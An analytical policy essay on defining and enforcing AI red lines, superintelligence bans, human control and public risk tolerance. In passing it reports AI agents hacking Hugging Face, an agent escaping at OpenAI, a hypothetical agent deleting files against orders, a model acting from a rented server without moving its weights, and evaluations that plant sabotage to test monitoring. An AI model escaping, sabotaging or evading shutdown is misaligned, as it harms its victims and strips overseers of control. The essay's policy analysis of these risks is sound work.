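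Defining this red line is harder than detecting when an agent crosses it. AI agents routinely start more instances of the same model to divide up a task, and their developers want them to. An agent could also rent a server and run a program there that keeps sending requests to the original model, which would let it act from a new place without moving its weights. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 can break into other people's computers without crossing this line.

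Governments would also have to decide whether a red line bans an act or the ability to perform it. An inspector who waits for the act may be too late to prevent harm. Testing for the ability produces a score, such as success in 40% of attempts, so someone has to set the highest score allowed, which makes the red line a capability threshold.

A single recording of an AI telling a customer that it is human would prove a violation of a ban on impersonation, but showing that a company complies is much harder. If inspectors hold 3,000 test conversations and find no lies, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. A service with a billion conversations a day could still lie in nearly a million of them. The ban would also need exceptions. A novelist may ask a model to play a human character, and a man who has lost his voice may use AI to speak with a copy of it. Drafters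 could limit the ban to deceiving someone who doesn't know that a machine is involved, but then a violation would depend on what the listener knew, which the company's records may not show.

No general-purpose model behaves perfectly, so a regulator enforcing a rule that says "never" has to decide how many failures justify a penalty. If a red line says AI must never help to make a biological weapon, any of the 2% of harmful requests that get past the invented virus model's filters could lead to a violation. The regulator could ban the model, and probably every other model with any knowledge of virology, or tolerate some rate of failure. Tolerating failures requires the same decision about residual risk that red lines were supposed to avoid.

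Red lines can still be useful. One signatory, Ahmet Üzümcü, used to run the organization that enforces the treaty banning chemical weapons. That treaty prohibits toxic chemicals according to their purpose, which inspectors can't see, but it also lists particular chemicals that they can measure. An AI treaty could similarly combine a broad prohibition with a list of acts that inspectors can check for, such as moving model weights out of a registered data center without a signed authorization. The list would miss some violations, and officials would have to keep revising it.

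### Two conditions for lifting a ban

A month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most intellectual work. The ban would stay in place until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do the work "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". According to Wikipedia's *Superintelligence ban*, the signatories include Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson.

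A March 2026 draft bill for a moratorium on new AI data centers (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes the statement alongside a 2023 open letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. It would have been easy to tell when six months had passed, but not whether the pause had made anyone safer. The newer statement ties the end of the ban to conditions its signatories care about, but somebody has to judge when those conditions have been met.

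To measure scientific consensus, a government could survey researchers. Suppose it asks 1,000 of them for the chance that a proposed superintelligent system would cause a catastrophe. Of these, 700 answer 0.1%, 200 answer 5% and 100 answer 30%. The median is 0.1% and a large majority considers the danger small, but the average is about 4%:

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.07%.

Whether this is a "broad consensus" on safety depends on how much weight the worried tenth should get and on whom the government invites. Employees of AI companies know the systems best but may profit from a favourable answer, while people who think the work is too dangerous may have left the field. Since nobody has agreed on what "safely" means, two researchers could also both answer 0.1% and disagree about whether that is safe enough.

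The statement's question is whether superintelligence *will* be built safely, and the answer depends partly on how people behave. A researcher might be convinced that a method works and still expect a company in a hurry to skip much of it.

Critics could add that researchers can hardly reach a consensus about a system the law forbids anyone to build. Supporters can reasonably reply that scientists can study weaker systems first, and that anyone who proposes a possibly irreversible step should have to supply the evidence. But weaker systems may not behave like stronger ones, so even evidence gathered honestly could leave experts divided indefinitely.

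The vagueness hardly matters at present, because a loose criterion can give a clear answer when the facts are far from the threshold. In November 2026 the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that nobody yet has a method to guarantee that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). No plausible survey would find a consensus that superintelligence is safe while a government's own experts are writing this. The vagueness would start to matter if safety research went well and brought the facts closer to the threshold.

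The obvious measures of public buy-in are an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. A referendum in one country would leave out most of the people exposed to the risk, while a worldwide poll would include them but give no government authority to act. Support can also change quickly, so the rule would need to specify whether 65% in one month is enough or whether support has to last for several years. The statement gives no figures and names no body to decide whether its two conditions are met. This is normal for a petition, but a law with the same conditions would need to specify the figures and the body.

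### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a prohibition in Congress in September 2026, but theirs would be permanent, with no conditions for lifting it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress but reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed it.

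*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Under the first definition, a system only has to equal human ability across a broad range of tasks to count as superintelligence, though most people use the word for something far beyond human ability. The summary doesn't specify whether "human" means an average adult or a leading expert, or how many tasks make a broad range. If a model equals an average office worker on 60 of 100 tasks and a top specialist on five, lawyers could argue either that it meets the definition or that it doesn't. The second definition is closer to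 what the sponsors fear, but laboratories can't test for it directly, because that would mean letting a model try to overthrow humanity.

This is presumably why the bill also bans "precursor" traits, which people might observe earlier. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill as defining these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* carries a statement from Sanders' office that the bill also targets dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands".

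Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers in this way and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their account, existing models have at least two of the banned traits. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who ignored signs that her model was good at hacking might commit a crime without wanting to build anything dangerous.

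The sponsors don't appear to regard the first point as a mistake. They presented the abilities of today's models as the reason for the bill, and Sanders summed up his purpose as "slow it down". A definition that covers current frontier models suits someone who wants a halt, but it fits less well with the rest of the bill. The pause is supposed to end once the new department has a process for reviewing models, yet the most capable models could never pass that review if the ban on precursors stays in force.

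The sponsors' approach resembles the control of nuclear material, where inspectors also look for an ingredient so that they can act before an explosion. But inspectors can measure a uranium sample's enrichment and compare it with a limit, while the capacity to "greatly accelerate" research has no unit of measurement. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and inspectors treat anything from 20% upwards as highly enriched.

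### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract Republicans. Recursive self-improvement usually means AI that designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. When an interviewer asked him how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term once and never defines it.

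Any definition has to distinguish a dangerous process from AI companies' ordinary use of AI tools, which is already extensive. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. If the law measured research by spending, AI agents would already be doing about two-thirds of OpenAI's research.

A law could instead forbid research in which no human approves the next step. But an employee could approve every step without reviewing it, and the oversight rule in the draft SAFE AI Act has the same weakness.

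A third option is to define the term by its effect, so that the ban applies only if each generation of AI speeds up the next. Suppose the first new model takes 12 months to develop, and research goes 1.5 times as fast with each model as with the one before. Company A can use AI to speed up all of its development, while company B spends six of the first model's 12 months on training runs and tests that can't be shortened.

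| Model | Months to develop at company A | Months to develop at company B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 6.2 |

In theory, Company A could develop any number of models within three years, while Company B would always need at least six months per model. Both use AI to improve AI, but only A's progress is runaway. After two models, A's development time is eight months and B's is ten, a difference that an ordinary delay could hide. By the time an inspector could be confident which company was which, A might be releasing a new model every few weeks. This is a good argument for a ban that applies early, even though it will catch some harmless companies, or for a different kind of rule, such as the limits on capability growth in the draft SAFE AI Act.

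### What the British government means by control

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 based on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four guardrails. The first is that AI should do "what we want" and that people should be able to "tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

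The first guardrail requires obedience, detection and intervention. Read strictly, the obedience requirement cannot be met for now, since the AI Security Institute knows of no method that ensures it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

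Detection and intervention are easier to test. An evaluator could secretly instruct agents to sabotage 100 tasks, then count how many attempts the company notices and how many it stops within an hour. If it noticed 90 and stopped 80, a regulator would still need a pass mark, but would have results to compare with it. Some real cases are clear failures of detection even without a pass mark. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only days later, from the victim.

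The word "we" also leaves unclear who should control AI. Burnham says elected governments should shape AI's future, but a model can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm everyone else. A government that used AI to spy on its citizens could have it fully under control. The guardrail about keeping AI away from bad actors may be meant to cover this, but the G20 countries are unlikely to agree on which governments are bad actors.

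### What OpenAI's leaders mean by control

On the day Burnham spoke, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their slogan is similar to Burnham's, but their worry is different. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI may be "beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

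Suppose a finance ministry takes advice from an AI that has been right for ten years. Officials can overrule it at any time but never do, because none of them can follow its reasoning well enough to object. The ministry seems to meet the British test, since the AI does what officials want and they can step in. Altman and Brockman would still have reason to worry, because people no longer really make the decisions. Conversely, a mediocre agent that deletes a company's files against orders fails the British test but is far too weak for OpenAI's limits to matter.

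Altman and Brockman propose that the limits loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model gives the words that actually come next a typical probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and if that probability rises to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3.

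Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it remains informative after models get nearly every answer right on many other tests. But it is an odd way to compare AI with people, because language models have been better than people at predicting text for years without being superintelligent. It also covers only part of what makes a model dangerous, since better tools or further training can make an agent much more capable without improving its base model's perplexity. Two companies also can't compare scores unless they use the same text.

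Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that their statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if a company broke it. The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

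Downes is right about the text, but Altman and Brockman offer the start of a test. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This overlaps with the British idea of telling when AI is going wrong, and an outsider could measure it the same way, by planting sabotage. OpenAI says it stopped work on its strongest models for a time after an agent escaped in September, "at a real competitive cost". This suggests that the company can act without an agreed limit. But it released GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

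Several organizations are now due to write more specific standards. Stan reported that companies in the White House accord have until the end of January to adopt their own minimum standards for controls. The AI Security Institute has promised details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If the institute defines control by how quickly people notice and stop a misbehaving model, governments could at least debate how many minutes that should take.

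## Public views on acceptable risk and measures of benefit

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its ban in place until there is "strong public buy-in", and several proposals for a numerical risk limit would give the public a say in choosing it. Pollsters often ask people whether AI worries them but seldom ask whether a specific probability of harm is acceptable.

### What Australians would accept

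A 2025 University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians is one of the few to state probabilities. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and lengthened lives by 20 years.

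The delay question, as Noetel describes it, includes a figure for what people gain by waiting but none for what they lose, such as patients who die because a treatment arrives ten years late. Support for the delay also does not mean that people would accept the remaining 0.5% risk. The climate question is better in this respect because it includes a valuable benefit in return for the risk, but respondents were evenly divided on it.

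Legislators who tried to turn these answers into a limit would get very different results depending on which answer they used. Airline accidents kill about 150 people a year. Suppose the law allowed AI the same average toll, and the only danger were an event that killed all 8 billion people. The permitted yearly probability would be:

150 / 8,000,000,000 = about 1 in 53 million.

Over a century, that comes to about 1 in 530,000. If the legislators instead set the limit for a century at the 1% that half of the same 933 people did not refuse, it would be more than 5,000 times looser.

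Noetel compares the aviation answer with forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, made by people who had done well in prediction tournaments. On that basis he calls AI at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, which implies an average of 600,000 deaths a year. This is a legitimate measure of expected harm, but nearly all of those deaths would occur in a catastrophe that may never happen. Respondents who wanted AI to be as safe as an airliner may have been thinking of ordinary accidents. The 1% question better supports his conclusion that the forecast risk exceeds what the public will tolerate, since even the lowest forecast is 2%.

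### Stop, pause or slow down

American pollsters have mostly asked about the pace of development, and their results depend heavily on the choices they offer. In September 2026 Public First asked 2,064 US adults to choose between two positions. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% said AI is "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits.

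Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. American opinion probably did not change that much in two weeks. When the only choices are to pause or to continue, many people who want slower development seem to pick the pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

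Other wordings produce larger majorities. In a poll of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, just under two-thirds backed a pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Fox News, 2025). Almost any policy except a race could count as "careful", so the Fox result is compatible with both a ban and a light disclosure law.

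A senator who wants a halt can therefore cite 48% or nearly two-thirds, and an opponent can cite 30%, without either misquoting a poll. Public opinion on independent oversight is much clearer. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. This result is more persuasive than the finding in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch, because the Quinnipiac question included a drawback. Few people would turn down a guarantee if they didn't have to give anything up for it, and engineers may be unable to provide one.

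None of these majorities chose a level of risk. "Independent safety standards" could mean anything from a filter requirement to a 1-in-a-million limit on risk, so supporters of either could have answered yes.

### Experts and the public on the same question

Researchers have asked experts and the public some of the same questions, but these are about how likely a disaster is, not how much risk is tolerable. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts, ordinary Americans and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at prediction) how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population.

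*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 audience members at a public book talk at Harvard in March 2026, using a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI was 50% before the event and 70% after it. The AI researchers' median had been 5%. People who go to a talk about AI risk are hardly typical, so the gap between 50% and 5% does not reveal much about the public. The 20-point rise, however, suggests that even people interested enough to attend do not hold their estimates very firmly.

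Experts' answers also depend on the question. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in one large survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who led that survey, replied in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, without suggesting any danger. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concludes that existential threats are not the main worry. Both kinds of result can be right, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation.

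Experts and the public may also mean different things by "catastrophe". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The paper counts a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, while the Australians who refused a 1% risk may have been picturing the end of civilization. The study first set the financial cut-off at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot, partly because estimates of existing damage already exceeded that figure. It also acknowledges that different kinds of harm are hard to compare, such as how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression.

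### Very small probabilities

Regulators in other industries use risk limits of around 1 in a million a year, but people rarely give answers that small in surveys. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that Americans' most common answer for the chance of extinction from AI this century was about 1%, while the median was 15% and the mean 26%. A questionnaire that accepts only whole percentages cannot record answers between zero and 1%, where nearly all existing safety limits lie.

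Even the way a pollster writes a probability can change the response. In 2000 the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that the patient had a 20% chance of being violent, 21% of the clinicians refused discharge. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would be violent, 41% refused. The clinicians judged such risks for a living, and the probability was fairly large.

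People also respond too weakly to the size of a small risk. In a 1999 review, James Hammitt and John Graham found that the amount people say they would pay to reduce a health risk usually rises much less than proportionally with the size of the reduction. Suppose respondents would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and $200 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance. The first answer implies that they value preventing one death at $10 million, and the second at $2 million. A legislature weighing a model's economic benefits against deaths would set a limit five times as strict if it used the first value instead of the second.

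Earlier questions in a poll can also affect answers. YouGov compared two American polls from 2023 on whether AI might end humanity. In one, people had already answered questions about AI surpassing human intelligence and about a pause in research. In the other, they first considered how likely humanity was to end for any reason, then rated AI alongside eight other possible causes, so they could compare it with risks such as nuclear war and asteroids.

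All this makes it a bad idea to write a poll's median answer into a statute, but a poll can still rule out some limits. If half the public refuses a 1% risk in return for enormous benefits, a government that allowed 5% could hardly claim public consent. A legislature could also test a proposed limit by polling people on it in several versions, as a percentage, as a number of deaths and in comparison with a familiar danger, and distrust any majority that appears in only one version.

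*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes the level of risk a society is willing to bear from the threshold above which someone must act. A poll might measure that level, but officials have to choose the threshold, allowing for bad estimates and disagreement. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that thresholds need a justification but reached no consensus on what it should be.

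### Small groups with time to think

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for structured public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, because engineers and companies have no authority to choose them. It says that no major jurisdiction has yet made that choice. The usual argument for deliberation is that people give more considered answers after hearing evidence and questioning witnesses than they do in a poll. But a single event can also move people a long way towards the speaker's view, as it did with the Harvard audience, so organizers need witnesses who disagree with one another.

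The best-known exercise on AI was closer to a large questionnaire. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and region, to help write a "constitution" of rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's, without discussing them. Software sorted the voters into two groups by opinion. The organizers kept statements that both groups supported and left out divisive ones, such as a proposal to put the needs of marginalized communities first.

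The public's rules overlapped by about half with the ones Anthropic had written, and put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. An experimental model that Anthropic trained on them did about as well on language and mathematics tests as a model trained on the company's own rules, and showed less social bias. The following year Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3, its next main model, which millions of people used. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should release the model or how much risk the company could take.

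In the same year, the campaign group Connected by Data convened a much smaller British panel that did deliberate, around the time of the government's AI Safety Summit. Its 11 members, picked by lottery to reflect the diversity of the population, attended talks, questioned experts and then wrote recommendations, which no government had promised to act on. The recommendations included a global governing body for AI and a larger role for citizens in British policy.

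A parliament's promise to consider a citizens' assembly's report can lead to a change in the law, as it did in Ireland on abortion. The Irish parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens and a judge, which recommended ending the constitutional ban in 2017. A parliamentary committee took up the proposal, and 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. An assembly could consider an AI risk limit in the same way, but it would need much more technical help, and its decision would cover only one of the many countries exposed to the risk.

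### The charge of pluralism washing

Critics use the term "pluralism washing" for consultation that makes a powerful organization look open to many views while it keeps control of every important decision. In 2020, Mona Sloane and colleagues criticized a similar practice in machine learning, which they called "participation-washing". In the Anthropic exercise, the organizers decided what to ask, which statements to merge or remove, and how to use the votes in training. Anthropic alone decided what to do with the result. A company could truthfully advertise that 1,000 citizens had helped write its model's rules, and customers might conclude that the public had some control over the company.

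Defenders of Anthropic's 2023 public consultation can argue that the alternative was a set of rules written entirely by employees. The consultation revealed differences between the employees' values and the public's, and Anthropic published enough of the process for outsiders to criticize it. A company can also learn from people without giving them control of its business, as it does when it tests a product. If critics dismiss every non-binding consultation as a sham, companies will probably stop holding them.

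Both sides have a point, and what a company claims about a consultation matters more than how many people took part. A company that consults people on how a chatbot should talk to them misleads the public if it cites the exercise as consent to risks the participants never discussed, but not if it presents the exercise as what it was. It is also useful to check whether the participants could have stopped anything the organizer wanted to do, which they could not in the Anthropic and British exercises.

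### What "beneficial" would mean as a measurement

Statements of what AI is for are even vaguer than those about safety. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". A January 2025 executive order by President Trump gives the aims of American AI policy as "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". A model that helped build a better missile might serve national security but fail OpenAI's test, because it would not benefit the people the missile was aimed at.

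"All of humanity" is also a very demanding phrase if taken literally. Many governments ask citizens to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and the OECD compares the results between countries. Suppose AI raises the score of 90% of people by 0.2 points and lowers the score of the other 10%, who lose their jobs, by a full point. The average rises:

0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08 points.

If AI benefited humanity on average but harmed one person in ten, an economist might recommend compensating the people harmed, but OpenAI's mission statement has no rule for deciding whether this outcome would count as a success.

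The OECD's Better Life Index covers 11 topics, including income, health, safety and work-life balance, and lets each user decide how much each topic matters. This allows for disagreement about what matters, but a regulator has to reach a single decision about a model. National indicators also change slowly and for many reasons. If life satisfaction fell by 0.1 points in a year with both a recession and a new AI model, statisticians would struggle to separate their effects.

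In 2020 the engineering association IEEE tried to bring such measures closer to individual products with a recommended practice, IEEE 7010. A developer identifies the people its system affects, asks what matters to them, and selects indicators from 12 areas of well-being, such as health, community, work and the environment. It then collects data before and after people use the system, and makes changes if the indicators get worse. A developer of an AI tutor could track pupils' anxiety and friendships as well as their marks. The practice achieves its main purpose of widening the range of things that engineers look at. But it has no pass mark and the developer selects the indicators, so companies have much the same freedom as they do on risk under the EU's Code of Practice.

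Reasonable measures of benefit can conflict, even for a single product. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Typical users wanted around $100 to leave for that long, which an economist would ordinarily take as a sign that Facebook made them better off. But those who left reported slightly higher well-being than those who stayed. A regulator could therefore have judged Facebook beneficial or doubted that it was, depending on which measure it used.

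Measures could conflict in the same way when scientists use AI. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 20 hypotheses a year and test 15. With AI, its staff save several hours a week, think of 40 hypotheses a year and test 20. The laboratory now tests a third more hypotheses, but its backlog of untested ones grows by 20 a year instead of five. People would call AI a success if they judged it by hours saved or hypotheses tested, but not if they judged it by the share of hypotheses tested, which fell from 75% to 50%. Patients would care about these numbers only if more of the tested hypotheses led to treatments.

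Pollsters can ask people whether AI is good for them. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. AI was failing by that measure, but the answers were predictions, and some respondents may have been judging AI more by the news than by their own use of it.

### Whether to regulate for benefit

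Some people conclude that regulators should focus on harm and leave benefits to companies and their customers. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1945 that governments should fight avoidable suffering instead of trying to maximize happiness, partly because people agree much more readily on what is intolerable than on what is ideal. Customers can also judge many benefits for themselves. For example, a scientist who finds an AI assistant useless will stop paying for it. But people can't opt out of some harms, such as exposure to a virus from a nearby laboratory.

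Americans lean the same way, though not overwhelmingly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half say the same about promoting innovation. In the Australian survey, 72% put managing risks ahead of driving innovation.

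The argument for considering benefits when regulating is that preventing harm has drawbacks, and a regulator who ignores them can do more damage than the technology. The delayed medicine in the Australian question would be a harm too, although no AI caused it. A rule based only on harm also leaves out whether the people exposed to a model's risks get anything in return.

Regulators can require evidence of benefit. Since 1962, American drug law has required manufacturers to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. They can do so because each drug has a stated use, so a trial can compare patients who take it with patients who do not. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and many of its benefits appear only after customers start using it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to weigh those benefits before they exist. It is probably more practical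 to require evidence of benefit for particular uses, such as diagnosis or teaching, and to let forecast benefits influence how strict the general risk limit is without letting them justify unlimited risk.
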